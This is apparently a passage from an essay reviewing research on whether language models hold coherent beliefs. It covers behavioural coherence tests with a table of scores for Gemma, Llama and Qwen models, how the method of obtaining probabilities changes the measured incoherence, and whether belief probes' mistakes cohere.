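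The other tests work similarly. The implication test checks whether being a dog implies being a mammal, and the transitivity test adds the premise that every dog is a mammal. Another test checks that nothing is both a mammal and a reptile, and another that Paris isn't in both France and Germany. The table gives the percentage of tests passed by the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Test | Gemma-3, 270M and 12B | Llama-3, 1B and 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B |
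|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19 and 19 | 23 and 23 | 17 and 21 |
| Implication | 80 and 45 | 69 and 50 | 83 and 64 |
| Transitivity | 81 and 40 | 53 and 35 | 76 and 56 |
| Exclusive kinds | 49 and 55 | 64 and 60 | 58 and 66 |
| Exclusive places | 19 and 24 | 32 and 16 | 9 and 13 |

The negation scores are far below 50%, so these models usually put both completions on the same side. The larger models do worse on implication and transitivity. In the implication tests, coherence requires "mammal" or its equivalent to be more probable than "dog". This held in 65% of tests for the smallest Gemma model but only 30% for the largest.

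But these scores reflect what people write more than what a model believes, so they don't show that larger models are less likely to think that dogs are mammals. People usually write that a Golden Retriever is a dog and rarely that it is a mammal, so a model that predicts text better should favour "dog". Richardson and colleagues warn against taking the scores to show that larger models reason worse. Hofweber and colleagues would add that coherence norms don't generally apply to models trained only to predict text.

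Even within one model, the amount of incoherence depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two methods for Qwen3.8-27B. The average violation of negation consistency was 0.293 when the probabilities came from the first word of the model's answer and 0.122 when the model wrote out a probability. Researchers who use behavioural tests don't have to choose a probe, but they do have to make a similar choice about how to obtain the probabilities.

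They also can't show that a particular direction is the right one. Even if a model gives coherent answers about the bakery and plans its trips accordingly, a CCS probe on that model might have found what Ana's neighbour thinks, or a feature like the one that involved bananas. And if the model's answers are incoherent, a probe might still have found a coherent set of verdicts that the model doesn't use when it answers. To link a probe's verdicts to the model's behaviour, researchers would need to compare them case by case, or alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

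### Do the mistakes fit together?

The strongest evidence for a web of beliefs would be mistakes that cohere with one another, because accuracy can't explain that coherence. None of these studies isolates a probe's mistakes and tests whether they cohere.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probe mislabeled 18% of the original statements and 63% of their negations. A mistake about a negation is coherent only if the probe also mislabeled the original. So, as a rough estimate, at most 29% of its mistakes about negations (18 of every 63) could have been coherent, again assuming that the negated statements were typical. This is strong evidence against a web of beliefs along that direction, but it comes from an old model and from late layers.

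Some of Schouten and colleagues' measures come closer, because they compare a probe's verdicts with each other instead of with the correct answers. They could in principle detect a conclusion that follows from a mistaken premise. But the reported averages combine mistaken and correct verdicts, so we can't tell from them whether the mistakes cohere. A researcher could instead take the premises a probe gets wrong and check whether its verdicts on the conclusions are wrong in the way we'd expect from those mistakes.

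Smolin and Wilder's method allows another test. It infers a model's degree of belief from the model's answers and decisions, and the inferred belief is sometimes confidently wrong. Suppose a model says that a healthy patient probably has kidney disease, recommends screening and accepts a bet on the diagnosis. A probe that reads the model's belief should mark "This patient has kidney disease" as true, while one that reads more accurate information inside the model should mark it false.
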